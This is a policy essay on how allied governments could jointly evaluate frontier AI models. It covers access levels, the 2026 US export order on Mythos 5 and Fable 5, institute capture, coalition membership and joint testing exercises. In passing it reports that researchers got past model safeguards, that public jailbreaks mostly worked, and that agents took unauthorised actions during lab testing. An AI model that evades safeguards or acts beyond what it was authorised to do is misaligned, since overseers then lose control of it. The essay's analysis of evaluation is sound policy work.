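Hurel and colleagues list protections by type of risk and call for security measures at every level of access. Their matrix rates seven kinds of access as a low, medium or high risk for each kind of harm, where "high" means an attack would be much harder without that access. Permission to change a model's internal workings is the most dangerous, since an intruder could alter how the model behaves for everyone who uses it afterwards. Permission only to read them carries a high risk of theft. Permission to ask the model questions is among the safest kinds of access overall, but it still carries a medium risk of theft. Stolen passwords, and accounts that stay open after a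 test ends, increase the risk at every level. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative, and some of the threats are still theoretical.

The threat evaluations in the Hoover essay would usually need at least AL2, because they may involve further training of the model. Asking the model questions is a weak test on its own, because an evaluator can try only so many and tends to choose ones that match existing suspicions. The evaluator may need AL3 to understand why a model behaves as it does.

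At AL3, the coalition body would itself become a target for spies. Zelikow and colleagues think the most dangerous kind of evaluation will probably need the highest level of security for AI systems, and they cite RAND research that found this level "does not seem feasible without significant government assistance". A young institution would therefore be sensible to do its AL3 work on a developer's premises or in an existing government facility, and to keep no copies of its own.

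### The order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two products built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of partners in Project Glasswing could use it to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total testing Fable's safeguards.

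Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter ordered the company to suspend access to both models for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter. The order took effect immediately. Because Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, it shut both models down for everyone.

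| Date in 2026 | Event | Who could use the models |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch | Fable 5: the public. Mythos 5: selected partners |
| 12 June | Export control order | No customers |
| 26 June | Government approves a limited return | Mythos 5: about 100 US organisations. Fable 5: nobody |
| 30 June | Government lifts the controls | No change until the next day |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | Fable 5: users worldwide. Mythos 5: talks continue on foreign partners |

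The letter cited national security but gave no details of the concern, according to Anthropic. The company later wrote that the government had seen a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the finding was narrow and that several weaker models, including competitors' products, could do the same things. Anthropic is an interested party, though it also says that researchers at CAISI, the American testing office, judged the safeguards to be extremely strong. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that companies other than Amazon had also warned the government about the models, which gave it some reason for caution.

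The order affected people who had nothing to do with the dispute. Legion, a start-up that makes AI for lawyers, sued on 23 June because its developers in Canada had lost access, SC Media UK reported. The EU had been offered Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation and lost it within days, according to Chatham House. As worded, the order also covered British evaluators at AISI, who had helped test Fable 5 before its launch. It is unclear from public accounts whether they still had access on 12 June.

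American evaluators at CAISI kept working during the suspension, testing both the old safeguards and the new ones that Anthropic built in that period. Anthropic mentions no foreign institute in its account of the repair. Mythos 5 came back on 26 June for American organisations only.

None of the accounts by Anthropic, Chatham House and RUSI mentions consultation with allied governments before the order. London or Brussels may have been warned privately, but the immediate deadline left allies little time to object. European leaders met President Trump and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at a G7 summit soon afterwards. According to RUSI, they did not discuss the order and the meeting produced nothing conclusive.

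The restrictions ended through a bargain between Anthropic and the administration. Anthropic added a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases and made its new commitments to the government. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the company had "agreed to proactively detect and address security risks", according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. SC Media UK says that Fable 5 returned with a system for verifying nationality, but Anthropic announced that the model was returning to users worldwide and mentioned no such system. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not begin testing Mythos 5 until September.

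### What would have kept foreign evaluators working

The usual routes to access would have failed on 12 June. Anthropic would have had to obey the export control order even if it had promised access in a voluntary agreement or a contract, and no American court is likely to make a company break an export control to honour a contract. A European statute could have led to a fine but would not have secured access to the model, and the Commission's powers under the AI Act did not apply until August anyway.

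Embedding evaluators in the company would have failed too. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees, so it would have locked out a British evaluator based in San Francisco. Civilian leadership offered no protection either, since the Commerce Department, the civilian department that houses CAISI, sent the letter.

A coalition body with American citizens on its staff could have had them continue testing, provided that Anthropic kept the models running for them, as it evidently did for CAISI. Anthropic describes the order as covering access to the models, not test results, so the American staff might also have been able to send their conclusions to London. The allies would then have relied on their American colleagues to tell them what the tests found, at a time when the US government did not trust foreigners with the model.

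An ally could also hold a copy of the weights in its own secure facility. The US government couldn't switch that copy off, although if it ordered a shutoff, continued use of the copy might put the company in breach of American law. The objection is that any extra copy could be stolen, so each one needs the most expensive kind of protection. Neither Anthropic nor the US government would readily give up control of a copy.

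The best protection would be an exemption in American law, agreed beforehand, for named and vetted evaluators from allied institutes. It could require the government to consult allies before cutting off their evaluators, or at least to give them notice and a reason. If the exemption rested only on a memorandum or a president's order, the same president or a later one could withdraw it. An act of Congress would be harder to undo. The exemption would leave the United States free to stop sales to foreign customers, which was presumably the main purpose of the order, while allied testers continued to study the danger that had prompted it.

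Congress might reasonably ask why it should limit the president's power to shut out allied institutes. Chatham House offers a partial answer, arguing that excluding them weakens the shared evidence needed to handle a cross-border crisis and does nothing to prepare the United States for one. The United States would also lose some of its best outside testers, which matters because its own office is smaller than Britain's. The argument is fairly strong for Britain, which has a large institute and long experience of handling American secrets, but weaker for countries that would mostly receive results.

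RUSI has a more modest proposal, which would help even without an exemption. Governments and companies would agree on common terms for levels of access and publish the criteria that trigger a security review. Allies would at least know what might lead to another order, and a company could point to the agreed criteria when a government asked for more. Anthropic accepts that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is transparent and "grounded in technical facts".

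### Company goodwill and the risk of capture

Critics of voluntary access have long expected capture, in which a watchdog comes to serve the organisations it is supposed to watch. Evaluators who need a company's permission for the next test may soften their report on the current one. The Hoover design adds a financial concern, because governments would rely on a few companies for their defence and so, as Zelikow and colleagues acknowledge, would have an indirect interest in those companies' profits. People also move between the two sides. Anthropic has announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of Zelikow's co-authors, will become its chief global affairs officer. His appointment is not evidence that the 2024 essay was biased, but a coalition body would need rules about such moves.

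In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI, though comparable American organisations had received it. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relayed the claim that this was the first time a major model had been kept from the institute before launch, but TNW had not verified the story itself. Anthropic had not publicly explained the decision. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute which depends on companies volunteering their models "has no teeth", and called for mandatory testing.

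AISI does not appear to be captured by the companies whose models it tests. In August, a few weeks before the report, its testers had caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions in the laboratory. No public evidence links that criticism to the missing model. But a cautious official at another institute would remember the sequence when drafting the next report, so a company could discourage criticism without intending to.

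The British government replied that AISI still works closely with the industry and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week. On this view, one missing model may reflect a single decision rather than a policy. Companies also benefit from the tests, because AISI finds faults that they would rather fix before launch. After an accident, a developer that had avoided a respected examiner might have to explain why in court. But these incentives are weakest when a company is in a hurry or expects bad results, which is when an independent test matters most.

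If testing were mandatory, a company that refused would have to give up the market or pay a penalty, whereas it can simply decline a voluntary test. Companies might also cooperate more grudgingly, as the EU AI Office seems to have found. A law could combine the two approaches by creating the right to test and having a separate office with no power to fine do the testing. That would keep most of the arm's-length relationship that Zelikow and colleagues want without letting companies decide whether to grant access.

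British law would help less if the pressure came from Washington. UK officials reportedly fear that American AI companies are turning protectionist to align with the Trump administration. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute argues that Washington increasingly regards its lead in AI as a security asset, and so may see a British-led network of testers as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. RUSI uses "capture" for this reverse case, in which governments bend companies to their will. Each company negotiates with the administration alone, and being a trusted partner can bring valuable government contracts. A company may therefore stop giving foreigners access to its models before anyone orders it to.

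A coalition body could depend less on the companies it tests by taking no money from them and by hiring enough skilled staff to judge their work. It could also commit to announcing every refusal of access, naming the company and the model. This would cost almost nothing and require no new law. In the case of Mythos 5.1, the public had to learn of the missing test from a newspaper.

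## Who belongs: a small core, a wider group or every state

Any joint body has to decide who can join, just as a law that kept allied evaluators working through an American export ban would have to say which allies it covered. The right answer depends on what the members would do together. Scientists from almost any country can help write a public report on AI risks, but very few governments could safely hold a model built to do harm. Zelikow and colleagues therefore propose three circles of cooperation with different members and tasks.

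### The three circles in the Hoover essay

The core circle would do the most dangerous work, evaluating threats and developing countermeasures. It would start with the partnership between the British and American institutes and then expand. Zelikow and colleagues want a "coalition of the ready, willing, and able", but they don't name the next members. They wrote that whether and how to approach other American allies might be the hardest and most important choice of 2025.

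The wider circle consists of the suppliers' group for chips and other hardware and the community of AI institutes, which would meet to discuss common safety problems. A state in the core could belong to both, just as allies who work together on nuclear weapons also sit in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Zelikow and colleagues would even welcome China into the suppliers' group if China set up its own AI institute.

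Zelikow and colleagues also discuss a bargain for this circle, based on President Eisenhower's 1953 Atoms for Peace initiative, which offered help with civilian nuclear technology to countries that gave up military uses. In the AI version, the leading producers would share the benefits of safe systems, and the other members would accept safeguards on AI at home. They take no position on this bargain because governments had not yet worked out their relations with their own companies.

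The outer circle is for shared science and open to countries with no part in the sensitive work. Its main activity would be the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, whose panel already includes China. Zelikow and colleagues fear that the report would become slow and politicised inside the United Nations. They would prefer it to work with the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, or to have the network of institutes host its secretariat. China belongs to neither, so both options would need a special arrangement to keep China involved.

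| Circle | Members | Tasks | Conditions of entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | United States and Britain first, then selected allies | Threat evaluation, countermeasures | Trust, technical skill, ability to guard dangerous models |
| Wider | Hardware suppliers; states with AI institutes, possibly including China | Export conditions; common guidance and standards | Control of a key input, or a working institute |
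| Outer | Any interested state | Scientific reports, dialogue, access to benefits | Few or none |

The essay sets few formal conditions for membership, and most of those in the table follow from the tasks. Separate circles let a government take part in some of the work without qualifying for all of it. But states outside the core may have to adopt safety standards based on evidence they have never seen, and the core would decide how much of it to release.

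Governments have already accepted unequal commitments within a single grouping, and more of them signed the looser ones. Pax Silica, an American initiative on the AI supply chain, had 24 members in June 2026, while 35 countries had signed its joint statement on AI opportunity, according to The Sentinel's *US-Led PaxSilica Alliance Expands to 24 Countries, Strengthens Global AI Cooperation*. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that only ten states signed the initiative's declaration on security in November: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

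### Why the Five Eyes are not the automatic core

Zelikow and colleagues say that extending the work to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance "should not be an automatic reflex". Its members, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, look like a ready-made core because they already exchange secrets. But the alliance grew out of the Second World War and the interception of communications, and a country can be very good at interception and have little to offer in testing AI models. Zelikow and colleagues would use the alliance's experience of building trust and catching spies across borders, but decide on membership separately.

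Comparing the Five Eyes with the Network supports caution about using the alliance as the core. All of the Five Eyes except New Zealand belong to the Network, but a core limited to the alliance would leave out five Network countries, including France and Japan. However, common rules for vetting staff and handling documents take years to develop, and a core that included France or Japan would probably need to negotiate some of them again.

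Britain has been adding partners one at a time. In May 2026 its institute agreed to share research and information on frontier capabilities with Australia's, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. An agreement with Canada followed in October. Its text, reproduced in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*, covers possible staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, with Five Eyes channels for some sensitive reports.

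Both partners belong to the Five Eyes, so familiarity evidently matters. But Britain is also seeking partners outside that alliance. Its technology secretary, Liz Kendall, named France and Germany alongside Canada as "middle powers" with which it would work on AI security, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Such agreements let a new partner prove itself on less sensitive work before anyone considers it for the core.

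### What another member adds and what it risks

A new member can bring testers, specialist knowledge and intelligence that the others lack. It also brings legitimacy. If only the United States declared a Chinese model dangerous, many governments would suspect a commercial motive. They would find the same warning harder to dismiss if it came from ten countries. But each new member is also another possible source of leaks.

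A simple calculation gives a sense of the risk. Let *p* be the chance that a given member has a serious leak in a given year, and *n* the number of members. If leaks are independent, the chance of at least one is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 2 per cent. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then 1 − 0.98³, or about 6 per cent, for three members and about 18 per cent for ten. Over ten years, it rises to about 45 per cent for three members and 87 per cent for ten. Even a very small coalition should therefore plan for a leak.

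Independence means that a leak in one country does not change the chance of a leak in another. That is unlikely if the members use the same software or store documents on a shared system, since one flaw could expose them all. Such links make the chance of at least one leak smaller. If ten members, each with a 2 per cent chance of leaking in a year, always leaked together, the chance of any leak would be only 2 per cent, but a single failure would compromise all ten. If their leaks never coincided, the chance would be 20 per cent. Assuming independence gives a figure near the top of this range, but it does not show how much a coalition could lose at once.

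The assumption that all members are equally risky is probably more misleading. If a fourth member with a 10 per cent chance of a leak joined three members at 2 per cent each, the combined chance would rise from 6 to 15 per cent. Adding five members at 2 per cent each would have about the same effect. Spies would also concentrate on whichever member guarded its secrets worst. An admissions rule should therefore depend more on each applicant's security than on the number of seats.

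The formula also assumes that every member holds the same secrets. If only three of ten members hold the dangerous models and the other seven receive conclusions, the chance of losing a model through a member is still about 6 per cent. This is the best argument for concentric circles, because the coalition can have the legitimacy of ten members while only three are in a position to lose a model. The companies that make the models can still lose them, however few governments belong.

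A similar calculation favours a larger group. If each institute had an independent 10 per cent chance of finding a grave fault that everyone else had missed, three institutes would have a 27 per cent chance of finding it between them, and ten would have a 65 per cent chance. Independence is doubtful here too, because institutes that follow the same guidance will tend to miss the same faults. A member that tests in an unusual way is therefore more useful than one that repeats the usual tests. But a member needs access to the model to contribute, and that access also makes it a risk.

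### Anglo-American nuclear sharing, 1942 to 1963

Zelikow and colleagues compare choosing core members with the argument over who should share American nuclear secrets, which occupied top leaders in the United States and allied countries between 1942 and 1963. Britain had begun its own bomb project, code-named Tube Alloys, during the war. At a conference in Quebec in August 1943, it merged this work with the American Manhattan Project, in which Canada also took part.

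Even in that small group, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union. But the partnership ended because Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act (the McMahon Act) in 1946. The act stopped the US from exchanging weapons information with other countries, including Britain and Canada, which had helped build the bomb. Britain's wartime agreement with the president did not protect it from the new law.

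Britain continued alone and tested an atomic bomb in October 1952, but the next month the United States tested a far more powerful hydrogen bomb. Britain successfully tested its own thermonuclear design in November 1957. The following July the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, which let them exchange nuclear materials, technology and information again. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, called it "the Great Prize". The agreement remains by far the most comprehensive of America's nuclear cooperation agreements.

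The exclusion lasted twelve years and did not keep Britain from getting the bomb, though it probably delayed the British programme and made it repeat work Americans had already done. Britain was readmitted when it had something to trade, but its tests may not have been the deciding factor, because the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 had given Washington a strong reason to pool scientific effort with its allies. Cooperation had also begun to recover before the agreement, when the United States arranged to supply the Royal Air Force with American bombs until Britain had enough of its own.

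Britain still depended on the United States after its readmission. In 1962 the United States cancelled Skybolt, an air-launched missile that Britain had planned to buy for its bombers. Macmillan had to negotiate a replacement with President Kennedy at an emergency meeting, and the two countries signed an agreement on Polaris missiles in April 1963.

France and West Germany were harder cases. France wanted its own nuclear weapons and tested its first bomb in 1960. The allies also had to decide how much say over nuclear weapons to give West Germany, a country they had been fighting fifteen years earlier. According to Zelikow and colleagues, the Eisenhower administration moved towards more sharing, and the Kennedy administration eventually retreated from it. These decisions, together with choices made in West Germany and Japan, led towards the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which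 set rules for nearly every state.

An ally shut out of AI testing today would find it harder to follow Britain's example. It could not easily build a frontier model to regain access, because a few companies have most of the money, chips and staff. Britain's main asset is its institute's skill at testing other people's models, and that skill will decline if the institute can't get access to new ones.

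### Britain's exclusion in September 2026

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give Britain's AISI their newest models until American agencies had tested them, according to a Politico report relayed in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners, and that it had followed this policy with every new frontier model.

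Given the report, the missing test of Mythos 5.1 may not have been Anthropic's decision alone. In a letter quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra fits a policy of making allies wait for access better than a complete ban.

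On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that he said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped bring about the conversations that led to the breakthrough. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

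This exclusion lasted weeks rather than years, but Britain again depended on American goodwill to end it. A core is a weak foundation for a larger coalition if one of its two founding members can suspend the other. If Washington insists on testing first, the founding agreement could give it a fixed head start, perhaps two weeks, after which the other core members would receive the model automatically. The United States could still repair its own systems first, and its allies would know when to expect the model.

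### A coalition of democracies or membership on set conditions

The most prominent recent proposal for a closed coalition comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argues that democracies should build AI according to their common values. They would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with each other and deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate safety rules, spread the economic benefits of AI among themselves and defend each other against hostile uses of it. The aim is to make membership steadily more attractive and staying outside steadily less so.

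His coalition would begin with "ideologically aligned democracies" and later admit other countries prepared to meet its standards, ideally until the whole world had joined. Besides meeting security requirements, members would have to reject AI-powered repression and have safeguards for civil liberties.

Amodei made a similar case at that month's inconclusive G7 summit. He told leaders that cooperation should cover access to frontier models and trade in chips and exclude China, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026).

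Amodei has a commercial interest in chip controls because they hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. His essay also thanks Cuéllar and Matheny, two of the four Hoover authors, for their comments, so the overlap between the two proposals is not fully independent support for either. One important difference is that Zelikow and colleagues would welcome China into the suppliers' group, while Amodei would use control of the same supplies to keep it behind.

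The alternative is to publish the conditions at the start and admit any state that meets them, whatever its form of government. An applicant might need secure facilities, vetted staff and a competent institute, and might have to accept inspections and report serious incidents. Applicants would know what to work towards, and existing members would not have to argue about whether an applicant was democratic enough. Members could check whether an applicant had met the conditions, though they could still disagree about the answer.

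Technical conditions can't show how a government intends to use what it learns. An autocracy with excellent security could pass every inspection and then use the coalition's research to monitor its own citizens. In a democracy, courts, journalists and opposition parties are more likely to expose this misuse. But democracies can also be unreliable partners, as Britain learned in 1946 and again in 2026.

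Washington itself doesn't apply a democracy test. Two of the ten signatories of the November declaration, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, are monarchies whose rulers do not answer to voters. Such partners also want a say. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati official, asked for trusted partners to be included in setting controls, so that all could apply similar standards "rather than having something that gets imposed" (Axios report in Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026).

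Some governments also belong to rival groupings. In July 2026 China and 28 other states founded the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization. KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) lists Kazakhstan as a founding member, and The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists it as a member of Pax Silica. Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* lists Kenya, a member of the Network, as a founder. A coalition that demanded exclusive loyalty would probably lose members like these.

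It makes sense for the core and the wider group to have different membership tests. Admission to the core has to depend partly on political trust, because a member could use a dangerous model for its own purposes and no inspection can rule that out. Meeting published conditions should be enough to join the wider group, where a dishonest member would gain much less. Published conditions would also give states that the core had turned down a reason to keep cooperating.

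### Risks that do not stop at the border

Jordan Ryan raises a more basic objection to Amodei's plan in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Toda Institute, 2026). A pathogen designed with the help of AI, or an AI system that had escaped control, would threaten people whether or not their government belonged to the coalition. Ryan concludes that dangers with global consequences need governance with global reach.

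He argues that a closed coalition would struggle with verification, since inspectors have to go where the risks are, including countries outside the coalition. It would also lack legitimacy among states that had no part in writing its rules. Developing countries with weak hospitals and poorly defended computer networks are among the most exposed, but Amodei's plan includes them only as recipients of benefits. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, made a similar case in Shanghai, where KBC reported him saying that "every nation needs a seat at the table".

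Ryan wants the UN General Assembly to begin work on verification before the next big advance in AI. The most exposed states would have a central role in setting standards for testing and reporting. A body with wider legitimacy than any single coalition would have authority to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

Zelikow and colleagues think universal controls on dangerous technology have a bad record. They find the experience of the Biological Weapons Convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the World Health Organization discouraging, and that of the nuclear agreements mixed. Such agreements can also take a long time. The United States and the Soviet Union took eighteen years to reach their first nuclear arms control agreement, the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, and did so only after the worst of their confrontation had passed.

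Ryan concedes part of this. Negotiators spent a decade on a system for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention, and the effort collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. He takes this as a reason to start designing inspections early. The episode also shows that universal bodies can fail if one powerful state withdraws, but it is a poor argument for preferring an American-led coalition, which would depend even more heavily on the same state.

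Ryan's case is weaker when applied to the core. A country can be exposed to a danger without being able to help prevent it, and giving every exposed country access to dangerous models would add to the risk. His point about verification applies mainly to China, which released nearly half of the 2025 models in Akimitsu's sample. *The Coalition*, by MIRI, a research institute that fears AI could seize control from humanity, proposes including the United States and China in the same coalition for a related reason. If the threat is the technology itself, the coalition has to include the two countries closest to building it.

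For most other states, early warning matters more than membership in the core group. They need to hear about a danger in time to act, and to have a say in what the warnings contain. For example, a health ministry with few laboratories knows better than officials in London or Washington how much notice it needs to prepare for an outbreak.

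## Sharing secrets, testing models together and reporting incidents

A warning about a dangerous model helps another country only if the government holding it is allowed to share it. Most of the rules on such sharing predate AI, and governments wrote them for intercepted messages and weapons designs. A joint body would have to follow these rules as soon as it took on an official seconded from a government.

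### How a secret crosses a border

Governments classify documents by the damage that disclosure would do. The American levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, and the British levels are Official, Secret and Top Secret, so two countries that exchange documents first have to agree which levels match. They usually do this in a security agreement that obliges each side to guard the other's documents as it guards its own. A reader needs a clearance, which a government grants after a background check, and a reason connected with their job, known as "need to know", so an evaluator who works on cyberattacks may not read the file on pathogens, even with a Top Secret clearance.

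Originator control causes more trouble for a coalition. Under this rule, the government that produced the information decides who else may see it, even after giving it to an ally. If the United States sends Britain a report on a model that can attack power grids, Britain can't forward it to Japan without US permission. The rule makes governments more willing to share, because they only have to trust the ally receiving the information, not all of that ally's partners.

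The rule works badly for documents with several sources. Suppose an assessment combines American intelligence that Britain, Canada and Australia may see with Japanese information that the United States, Britain and Australia may see. Only people allowed to read both parts can read the whole assessment. This excludes Canada and also Japan, even though Japan supplied part of the material.

A report on an unreleased AI model usually contains both government intelligence and trade secrets that the company disclosed to one institute. The institute may therefore need consent from both the government and the company before sending the report abroad.

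Intelligence services partly solve this problem with a tear line. Above the line, a report gives the full account with its sources. Below it is a shorter version that more people may read. For an AI test, the short version could name the model, the danger and the precautions to take, but leave out the prompts that revealed the danger. A health ministry can act on that version, but another testing institute can't use it to check the result. Members that receive only the short version therefore have to trust the members that wrote it.

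Export law may restrict even a person with every clearance. The US State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover both weapons and technical data about them. Showing such data to a foreigner counts as an export, even in California. Most commercial models fall outside these rules, but a test that uses weapons data might be covered. The Commerce Department applies similar controls to civilian technology with military uses, and in June 2026 it used them to bar foreigners from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Chatham House points out that the ban also applied to cyber defenders in partner countries.

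Exemptions from ITAR are possible but slow. Australia, Britain and the United States announced AUKUS, a pact on submarines and military technology, in September 2021. Congress changed the law in December 2023, and since September 2024 approved users in the three countries have been able to exchange much of what ITAR covers without individual licences, though some listed technologies still require them. This took three years, even among very close allies. AI testing could follow the same model, with a register of vetted people and organisations and a published list of exclusions.

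In June 2026, days after the ban, G7 leaders discussed a looser "trusted partners" scheme. It would give selected countries or companies access to advanced American models, partly to strengthen their cyber defences, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. Permission to use a model is a weaker right than permission to test it or see American test results, so evaluators would need separate terms.

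### How the Five Eyes built trust

American and British codebreakers began exchanging methods in 1941, before the United States entered the war, and formalized the exchange in 1943. A secret agreement of March 1946, now known as the UKUSA Agreement, succeeded the wartime one and continued the exchange in peacetime. Canada joined a few years later, and Australia and New Zealand became full partners in 1956.

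The 1946 agreement required the two sides to exchange everything in their field unless one asked for an exception and the other agreed. Most arrangements instead require an official to justify each act of sharing, which a busy or nervous official may not bother to do. The agreement also set common rules for handling and distributing the material, and barred either side from giving it to a third country without the other's consent. Over the years the agencies posted staff in each other's offices, so people who had to trust a foreign document often knew someone who had worked on it.

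Five months after the agreement, Congress passed the act that ended nuclear sharing with Britain. The exchange of intercepted messages continued, partly because few members of Congress could have known about it. Each partner could also intercept messages that the other could not, so both would have lost intelligence every week if the exchange had stopped. An AI coalition would lack that balance as long as most of the models its members want to test are American.

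The Five Eyes also punished a member without expelling it. The United States cut back the intelligence it gave New Zealand after the country closed its ports to nuclear-armed ships in the mid-1980s, but the alliance survived. A coalition body could write such partial suspensions into its rules, so that a quarrel about trade or defence would not end all joint testing.

In June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies issued a joint statement on AI, addressed to business leaders. They expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence, and added: "The timeline is not years, it is months." Their advice, mostly familiar, was to install security updates faster, isolate systems that need no outside connection, replace software that no longer gets updates and rehearse for a breach. CyberScoop noted that the statement cites no classified sources or methods for its forecast.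 A government outside the alliance would therefore have to take the timing on trust.

The five countries' interior and security ministers met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August. The New Zealand Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Five Country Ministerial Communiqué* (2024) already had a section on AI's security risks. According to the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026), the ministers committed to closer work with industry, including "enabling timely access to frontier models". They compared lessons from national exercises that simulated AI emergencies, and discussed which characteristics of a model might call for extra government scrutiny, but announced no criteria. The AI part of the 2026 communiqué does not require the countries to tell one another about incidents.

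It also doesn't specify who should get timely access. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 six days later, on 1 September, and Britain's institute had to wait for access. The long practice of sharing intelligence did not automatically extend to this new kind of secret.

Britain's October agreement with Canada, set out in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026), uses Five Eyes channels. This is a sensible short cut because clearances and handling rules already exist there. Ordinary exchanges about test methods can go directly between the two institutes. A partner such as Japan or France would need a new channel for sensitive information.

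### What Britain and the United States tested together

The American and British institutes signed their memorandum of understanding in April 2024. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, they planned at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model and would explore exchanging staff. The two countries also promised to share information about the capabilities and risks of AI systems. UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* adds that they would share access to models.

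In autumn 2024 both institutes moved on from a public model and tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They tested its abilities in biology, cyberattack and software development, and the strength of its safeguards. The American testers tried jailbreaks (tricks for getting past safeguards) that anyone could find online, and most of them worked. The institutes then tested OpenAI's o1 before its launch that December, covering the same three fields but not safeguards. o1 solved 45 per cent of 40 public hacking challenges, against 35 per cent for the best of the older models the American institute compared it with.

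Each institute ran its own tests, and they published the results side by side. Both reports came out within a few weeks of the models going on sale. They included scores, general methods and comparisons with older models, but not the questions from the institutes' private tests. Under this arrangement, neither government had to hand over its most sensitive test material.

After 2024 the public record depends more on the companies. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that American testers had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, and that British testers had attacked its safeguards against biological misuse. Such memoranda state intentions and do not normally bind governments, so this one did not ensure that the American office kept publishing its results in 2026 or that Britain got new models without waiting.

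### What the Network's exercises found

The Network's members have run joint exercises to find out whether institutes in different countries would get the same result from the same test. They used models that were already available, so nobody had to share secrets.

| Published | Leaders | Models | Tasks | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Academic knowledge; answering only from a given text; performance across languages | Several |
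| June 2025 | Singapore | Mistral Large, Google's Gemma 2 | Refusing harmful requests of five kinds | Ten |
| July 2025 | Singapore (leaks and fraud), Britain (cyber) | Open and closed models working as agents | Protecting sensitive data; resisting fraud; hacking challenges | English and several others |

The 2024 pilot showed that small differences in how institutes set up the same model could change its score. So if two governments report different results for one model, the first thing to check is whether they set it up the same way. A coalition that acted on a single test score, for instance by delaying a release, would need to agree on these settings in advance or expect the company to contest them.

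The exercise on harmful requests covered ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Institutes from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain took part. The published list of participants does not include the United States. The institutes tested the models with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks.

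The safeguards varied with the language and the kind of harm, and tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. The members also compared marking by another AI model with marking by human speakers of the language. A model can mark thousands of answers cheaply, but the human speakers did not always agree with its marks. Literal translation also caused errors, because a request that sounds criminal in one country may sound harmless or just strange in another. An American or British office could not easily do this work alone, and it gives smaller members something valuable to contribute.

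Tests of agents were harder to compare because an agent's result depends on how many attempts it gets, which software tools it can use and when the tester stops it. The participants treated the exercise mainly as a study of testing methods, and the scores are a poor guide to which model is safer.

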